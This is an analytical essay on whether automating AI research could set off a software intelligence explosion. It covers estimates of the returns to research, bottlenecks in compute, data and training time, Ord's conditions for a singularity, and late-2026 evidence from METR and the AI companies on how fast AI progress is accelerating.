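The returns to research effort, *r*, are roughly the number of times that software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last. *r* is about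 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

Nobody has to automate anything to estimate *r*, because human researchers face the same diminishing returns. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Measure how fast software becomes more efficient, for example by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a fixed standard.
2. Measure how fast research effort grows, usually by counting researchers or papers.
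3. Divide the first growth rate by the second.

This works because, in the Jones model, extra effort and harder problems cancel out when efficiency grows at a steady rate, so λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency. The ratio of the two growth rates is then λ/β, which is *r*. For algorithms in general, Forethought puts the typical efficiency gain at 28 per cent a year and the growth in programmers and computer science degrees at about 7 per cent, which gives an *r* of 4. (The report itself recommends an especially large grain of salt.)

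Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use more careful statistics in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013, so researchers can track how much less computing later versions need to play equally well. The statistical model has to allow for a gradual rise in Stockfish's efficiency, many small fluctuations, and one large jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. For most fields, the data show only an average trend, so researchers start with a loose guess about *r* and update it on the data.

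Forethought reports the central estimates as 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The uncertainty is large. For computer vision, the 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Only the estimate for language models has a 90 per cent range entirely above 1, from about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two ranges, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, are compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion.

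### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how quickly a fully automated loop might speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress about 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace from software alone. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months.

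The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that neither compute nor data limits it, and that *r* stays the same while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. It also assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, which is true of gains that let AI run on less compute. Gains in training produce cleverer researchers instead, and Chan and colleagues admit that treating the two kinds of gain as equivalent is questionable. The projection is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

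A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. The ratio is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. If λ is 0.7 and *r* is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes 17 doublings and about 32 months. By then software would be some 130,000 times as efficient, and *r* is much less likely to stay the same over such a range.

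### Problems with the data

Research effort is difficult to measure even in older industries. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The same problem arises in AI. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses shortcuts between layers that came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only papers about language would miss that work, but adding all the vision papers would include thousands that had nothing to do with language models.

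The choice of measure can change the estimate of *r* considerably. A narrow measure, such as staff at the leading companies, tends to grow quickly because it starts from a small base, and this makes *r* look low. A measure that includes universities grows more slowly and gives a higher *r*. The data often cannot settle which measure to use, because Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases none of them improves the model's fit significantly. In those cases the data cannot even rule out that research effort has no effect on progress. That possibility is absurd, but the failure to exclude it shows how little information the data contain about *r*.

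Measures of progress have problems too. Researchers usually have only one average growth rate for AI software and have to assume it was constant, although the arrival of models that reason at length may have raised it. Most estimates also leave out everything after pre-training. Forethought argues that improvements in later training and tools could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly do the same. Its best guess for *r* is therefore about 1 to 4.

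### Researchers or hardware?

The most serious problem is that hardware grew together with the research workforce. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* roughly estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year while research labour doubles and hardware quadruples. If all of the improvement came from labour, *r* is between 1.6 and 2. If nearly all of it came from hardware, because researchers could run more and larger experiments, *r* for labour is close to zero, and adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve little.

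Ho and Whitfill tried to account for both compute and staff, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. They estimate that about two-thirds of its research money went on compute, and with that weighting, total research inputs doubled about 1.7 times a year. Efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, so *r* is about 0.95.

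This estimate is for a company whose staff and hardware both grow. In a loop on fixed hardware, only the AI labour grows. Under a standard assumption about how far labour can make up for missing hardware, only labour's one-third share counts, so all of the estimates fall to a third of their size. Forethought makes a milder correction, because AI researchers might learn more from small experiments or use methods that need fewer experiments.

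| Estimate of *r* | While hardware grows | With hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.95 | about 0.3 |
| Forethought's best guess | about 1 to 4 | about 0.5 to 2 |

With the larger correction, each doubling would take nearly 50% longer than the one before, whereas Chan and colleagues project that each would take 25% less time. Which correction is more accurate depends on how well labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers to that question from two versions of their model.

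### Would AI researchers face the same returns?

Even a perfect estimate of past returns might be a poor guide to a closed loop. Economists developed the Jones model for a whole economy, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. A closed loop might increase research labour a hundredfold in a year or two. The model also has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

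AI agents may also be good at different things than human researchers. METR let agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then been unable to find the harder ones. The levelling-off comes from a single run on one task, though, and better agents might find more.

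On the other hand, the usual estimates of *r* treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. A thousand mediocre physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity, however long they worked in parallel. If AI research is like that, gains in capability would be worth more than those estimates suggest.

Returns must also fall eventually, since a fixed amount of hardware can only do so much. Forethought sees no reason to expect this limit to be just above human level, because people are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. That seems right, but the improvements that remain possible could still be very hard to find.

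### Today's loop, measured in points

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by studying the present, partly automated loop. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate how much one more point must help research for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

Across the models in Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute has been associated with a rise of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one point corresponds to roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. They estimate that the returns to research are about 1, because efficiency, research staff and chips have all been tripling every year. Once efficiency has risen by 15 per cent, it therefore takes about 15 per cent more research to keep improving at the same rate. A one-point gain is enough to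 sustain that rate if the better model makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

No one has measured the effect of that switch, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

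The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the true gain at Anthropic is plausibly more than twofold, because its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research. If labour is a third of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, even a fourfold gain for engineers would add only about 3 per cent a point. The feedback would then be about five times too weak, which is the lower end of Naam's estimate.

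But an average over 16 points can hide a rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each point helps research more than it used to, just as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect started at zero and rose in a straight line, with an average of 9 per cent, it would now be about 17 per cent, and the loop would already be past the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still triple, the returns are about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns are lower than 1 and the threshold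 is higher than 15 per cent. The calibration is useful mainly for showing which numbers are missing, and I would not put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 per cent.

### What companies could measure

AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, and for how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and running AI for research. No public data exist on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

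Experiments would be more informative. A company could randomly give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much each team improves training over several months. This would directly test whether a point is worth 15 per cent. It could also give teams random amounts of labour and compute, to find out how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

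These trials would show what extra research is worth now, but not how quickly the problems get harder. To find that out, a company could keep a team's hardware fixed for a year or two and record how much work each doubling of efficiency takes. It would also have to check that the improvements still work in full-size models, and Ho and Whitfill point out that few organisations have enough compute for this.

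*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that such experiments probably won't reveal much in the next year or two, because today's agents cannot do all of the research. Their returns will diminish whether or not a fully capable system's would. This is a fair objection to any single test. A company could partly answer it by repeating the test with each new model to see whether the gains level off at the same point or continue for longer each time.

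## Whether compute, data or the length of a training run would hold the loop back

Most estimates of the returns to research ignore shortages that might arise as the number of AI researchers grows. A closed loop would still need hardware for experiments, data for new models to learn from, a way to do the tasks that are hardest for AI, and time to train each successor.

### Compute for experiments

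According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to an explosion through software alone is that AI researchers would run out of chips for testing their ideas. How serious this is depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, like gas and electric heating. Complements are needed together, like bicycle frames and wheels, so a shop with ten frames can sell only ten bicycles however many wheels it has. Researchers might replace compute by choosing experiments more carefully and designing smaller ones. But they might also need more compute for every idea they have, because they eventually have to test it.

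Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, complements if it is below 1, and useful only in fixed proportions if it is 0. A standard formula for research effort, with *K* for research compute, *L* for labour and equal weight on each, is:

F = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If a company starts with one unit of each and adds AI researchers without adding hardware, research effort rises by these factors (at exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L):

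| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

When σ is 0.5, adding any number of researchers can at most double research effort. A closed loop on fixed hardware could then accelerate in the long run only if ideas were getting easier to find. If they were, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the fixed hardware eventually stops limiting research, and the loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, as in the simpler model. When σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of research inputs, which is why the estimates of *r* with fixed hardware were so much lower.

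Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate for σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

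They then counted experiments close to the size of the newest models instead of raw compute, and got the opposite result. Each calculation had become cheaper, but the newest models had grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as buyers do when they have no good substitute. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

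Neither estimate is reliable. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run, which is what the second version is supposed to study. In the first version, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Also, if raw compute were the right thing to count, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it reversed it. That slightly favours the version in which compute holds the loop back.

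The disagreement is really about whether experiments have to grow along with the newest models. Imagine that better algorithms make both training and running AI twice as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed standard, the same chips now support twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Neither runs short. But if a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the newest model, and the company uses the new efficiency to train a better model, the experiments grow too and the company can run no more of them than before. (It could choose not to train a better model for a while and spend the gain on experiments, but only by giving up some capability in the meantime.)

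Researchers can already predict certain results for large models from very small ones. But Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so a team that tested it only on tiny models might have underrated it. They think more research could plausibly make small experiments more informative, but this improvement would have to continue. If researchers learn to extrapolate from runs a thousandth of full size, they can run 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full-size run. If they never improve on that, compute will still limit them, though at a higher number of experiments.

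Automated AI researchers also need chips to run on, so Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for running them as a possible bottleneck separate from the compute for experiments. A company that moved half its experimental hardware over to running AI researchers would generate more ideas but have half as much capacity to test them.

### Data that machines can check

People are not writing enough new text for language models to keep learning mainly from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better at those tasks than they are.

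AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming has depended less on human examples. Companies rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers, so they need problems and a reliable checker but not written solutions. Much of AI research suits this method. If an agent claims that a change makes training faster, a computer can run the training and time it.

Results take much longer to check in some fields than in others. A program can check a proof in seconds, but to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, doctors have to wait long enough for some patients to have them. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at AI research while improving slowly at medicine. The lack of data would then limit the loop's uses more than it held back the loop itself.

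Some of AI research is more like medicine, though. A laboratory that spends a year on a new approach gets one result and can't see how the alternatives would have gone. Training a model to choose research directions using results like these would take a very long time. Ord suggests that performance may level off wherever answers can't be scored automatically, and that the available data lack a lot of information that people find hard to put into words. In his view, even unlimited efficiency need not produce a system better than people at everything.

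Better algorithms may make up for some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If a new method lets a model learn twice as much from each page, a fixed set of texts is as useful as one twice the size. This would help with subjects people have already written about, but it cannot supply the results of experiments nobody has done.

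### Tasks that AI is slow to take over

A loop that still needs people can keep accelerating only if their share of the work shrinks quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets out two conditions for such a loop and tests them against data. The conditions concern the limit set by human tasks and the supply of AI labour.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. The paper therefore infers how fast the human share of the work is shrinking from METR's time horizon. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It then estimates how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, using 96 tasks on which METR timed people. On its central estimate, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work that people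 still have to do. If they do 10 per cent of the work now, they will do 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two.

Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The paper attributes only 46 per cent of this growth to software, because part of it came from larger training runs, which a loop on fixed hardware would not have. It then compares progress with the growth in research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. With each doubling of cumulative research effort, the ceiling set by tasks that still need humans doubles 3.45 times, and efficiency, which determines the supply of AI labour, doubles 1.07 times. Both numbers are above the required 1, so on these central estimates the loop would accelerate, though efficiency is only just above the threshold.

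The paper also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range that reflects the published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only the human tasks shrink too slowly | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

As the paper points out, the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges the author chose. Comparing the two conditions is more informative. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

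That is a reason to worry less about hard-to-automate tasks, but not a strong one. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the paper has to extrapolate to projects that take months. If the calculation includes tasks from one hour upwards, each doubling of the horizon removes only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, though the condition still holds, with about 1.4 doublings instead of 3.45. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much research. And length may be a poor guide to difficulty. A good researcher might choose the next year's direction in an afternoon, which the paper would count as a short task.

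Gains in efficiency may themselves depend on more hardware. The paper's main source puts the gain at 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper also uses, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains depended on scale. Improvements that helped at any size made AI only about 2.6 times as efficient in total between 2012 and 2023. If a loop on fixed hardware could make only that kind of improvement, efficiency would double about 0.1 times for each doubling of research effort, and the loop could not accelerate. The paper gives this estimate a weight of one sixth. Its model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so even the simulations in which both conditions hold could run into the first limit.

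### Why a loop that moves in steps cannot reach infinity so easily

If every successor needs a three-month training run and the runs come one after another, there can be no more than four successors a year. Most mathematical models of the loop leave out this delay, so each gain improves research immediately. Ord shows that this simplification matters most for the claim that growth could be singular, meaning that AI progress would reach infinity at a finite date.

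Take a loop in which the rate of improvement is the square of capability, Ȧ = A², and capability starts at 2. The growth exponent is 2, and capability goes to infinity after half a year if the unit of time is a year. Now apply the same rule in yearly steps, where each system adds the square of its own capability to make the next:

A₍ₙ₊₁₎ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

Capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after four years, and the percentage gain rises every year. But capability never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps fit into any finite number of years. In the smooth version, capability reaches infinity before the stepped version takes its first step.

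For capability to reach infinity by some date, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a single second, only a limited number fit into a year. Rounds that keep getting shorter may still not shrink fast enough. If they take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, more than 12,000 fit into ten years, but infinitely many don't fit into any finite period, because the total time grows without limit. If they take ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on, the total is exactly one year, so infinitely many fit.

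Ord combines these points in a theorem. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In symbols, with ΔAₙ = A₍ₙ₊₁₎ − Aₙ for the gain in one round:

A(t) has a singularity ⇔ Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition and the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever shorter distances. The proof is short. If the times don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below some ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds happen before a fixed date and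 take capability past every finite level.

Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks as 1/n, and each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. The gains are enormous, but there is no singularity. In another, the generation time shrinks only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the gain in each round is only 1/n. This loop does reach infinity, but it takes about a hundred years if the first round takes one year, so meeting both of the theorem's conditions doesn't mean that a singularity would come soon.

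This is why Ord thinks we should expect, by default, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In the equations economists usually use, any growth exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, so faster-than-exponential growth always brings a singularity. Other smooth equations, such as Ȧ = A log A, give growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. In a loop that moves in steps, progress is faster than exponential if the percentage gain per round keeps rising without limit, even if the rounds never get shorter. A singularity also requires generation times to fall towards zero quickly enough, which real training, testing and manufacturing will almost certainly not allow.

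A measure can also reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If a system makes one mistake every 100 hours, then one every 1,000 and eventually none, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. It could go to infinity on METR's tasks while the system remained worse than people at other tasks.

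### What a floor on generation time does

Even without a singularity, shorter generations speed up progress a great deal. If each generation takes three months and doubles capability, four fit into a year and capability rises 16-fold.

If each generation takes half as long as the last, but never less than half a month, the first three take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or 5.25 months together. Halving again would give 0.375 months, so the fourth and all later generations take the minimum of 0.5. Thirteen of these fit into the remaining 6.75 months, which makes 16 generations in the year and a gain of 2^16, or about 65,000-fold.

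Without the floor on generation time, infinitely many generations would finish within six months and capability would become infinite. With the floor, only four generations finish in that time, so capability rises 16-fold and there is no singularity.

Once the loop reaches the floor, it completes 24 generations a year and stops accelerating, although growth is still exponential and far faster than before. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. Progress would begin at the steady exponential rate of human research, speed up as AI shortens the generations, settle into a faster exponential, and level off as it approaches some limit on intelligence, hardware, algorithms or data. Such a process could still be dangerous, because a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would bring ten years of progress every year.

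The example makes the strong assumption that a half-month generation improves capability as much as a three-month one. If each half-month generation brought only a sixth of a doubling, six of them would achieve no more than one three-month generation. Better algorithms can shorten the training run needed to reach a given capability, but companies may prefer to keep the run at three months and get a much better model.

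The same problem affects Chan and colleagues' projection of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months. By the ninth doubling, software efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks. To keep that pace, a company that still needed three months to train each model would have to make about a 64-fold gain (six doublings) with every generation, or find improvements that don't need a new training run. Chan and colleagues suggest making training more efficient and repeatedly improving the same model through later training, but admit it is unclear how far this can go. Forethought also expects long training runs to slow the loop, but thinks workarounds could still allow an explosion.

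### Software, chip design and chip production

The idea that a loop could keep shortening its own cycle comes from thinking about hardware. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI supplied the labour behind Moore's law. Ord describes his model as the speed explosion that Chalmers later discussed. In it, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so the model meets the Zeno condition.

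Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that a singularity could happen with much smaller gains than the doubling of speed per generation that Solomonoff assumed. If the machines of generation *n* were *n*² times as fast as the first ones, and the first generation took two years, infinitely many generations would fit into about 3.3 years. But if the machines were only *n* times as fast, there would be no singularity.

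Real chips do not improve just because somebody thinks faster. A designer who works a thousand times as fast still has to wait for a factory to make the chip and for somebody to install it. More of the thinking in Solomonoff's loop could go faster and faster while the other steps took as long as before. The delay depends heavily on what AI is improving:

| What AI improves | Rough time for one round | What the next round has to wait for |
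|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools around a model | Seconds | A new version to run |
| The way developers train a new model | Months | Experiments and the training run |
| Chip designs for existing factories | Usually years | Manufacture and installation |
| The technology for making chips | Up to decades | New science, machines and factories |

The fastest loops have the least room for improvement. Ord thinks an agent that rewrites its own instructions is very unlikely to take off if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model changes much more but takes months. A successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that now print the finest patterns on chips could make all of AI cheaper, but might take decades to develop.

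These loops also depend on one another. Once an agent has found most of the useful changes to its own instructions, it needs a better model to improve further. Developers may find many ways to train better models on the chips they have, but if those run out, they need more or better chips. This is why an explosion through software might be very fast for a while and then slow to the pace at which people, or robots, can build factories. AI could speed up this stage too, by helping to design chips and running the machines that make them, but the factories would still have to be physically built.

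## How far the loop has closed, and whether progress is speeding up

By late 2026, AI was doing a large and fast-growing share of the work at the leading AI companies, while people still set the direction. It is harder to tell whether this makes AI improve faster, because a company can automate much of its work without removing whatever limits its pace. The best evidence about speed comes from one company, Anthropic, and from outside evaluators who could not publish most of what they saw.

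### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Even if AI writes a very high share of the code, the effect on the pace of progress may be modest. If engineers used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI now writes four-fifths of it instantly, they save 32 per cent of their time and get through their work about 1.5 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up less, because it also involves waiting for experiments and training runs.

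Anthropic published a broader measure in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It rated Claude as having "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This may be right, but AI has presumably taken over the easier tasks first, and the rest may take longer.

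OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, in a post titled *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks, of the kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The definition does not include choosing the tasks, and OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions that OpenAI also wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

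The two companies' measures are hard to compare, because one company counts who leads the work and the other describes what a system can do. In their October 2026 RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated or how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. Nobody reports how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. That would be the most useful figure for judging whether the loop has closed, because AI could write every line of code for years while people supplied all the ideas. No company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda.

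In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two case studies from July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) handed over more of the process. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two case studies are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, the result fits what the ZGCM Team reported about its own small model, where AI was much better at running experiments than at designing the research.

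### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for analysing the data, but no payment.

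METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to offset diminishing returns. After seeing the data, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that a program or another model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its staff still disagree about how to read the evidence.

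The main public evidence on whether progress is speeding up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of this depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The company's technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave the acceleration as 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate, but he says the internal models rule this out. Three models are a small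 sample for that conclusion, though they are the most relevant ones if the pace has changed recently.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing nearly 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

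Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but they saw "signs of life" and expected such contributions to become more important soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore happened while the loop still needed people. This counts against the view that progress changes pace only when the last human step disappears, but we can infer little from it about how much faster a closed loop would be.

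### How far to trust the doubling

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean the acceleration was smaller than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

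METR gives other reasons why the estimate might be too high. AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

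The concern about easily checked tasks applies to nearly all the data on AI progress. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. Since the new kind of model may explain that acceleration, a faster pace is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

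Naam thinks that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does at real research. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration in September and reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat in 2026. This does not directly contradict METR, since he wrote before METR published and they studied different companies and tasks. Models could improve twice as fast at well-specified problems while barely improving at the messier ones that hold research back. That acceleration would be real but would do little to strengthen the loop.

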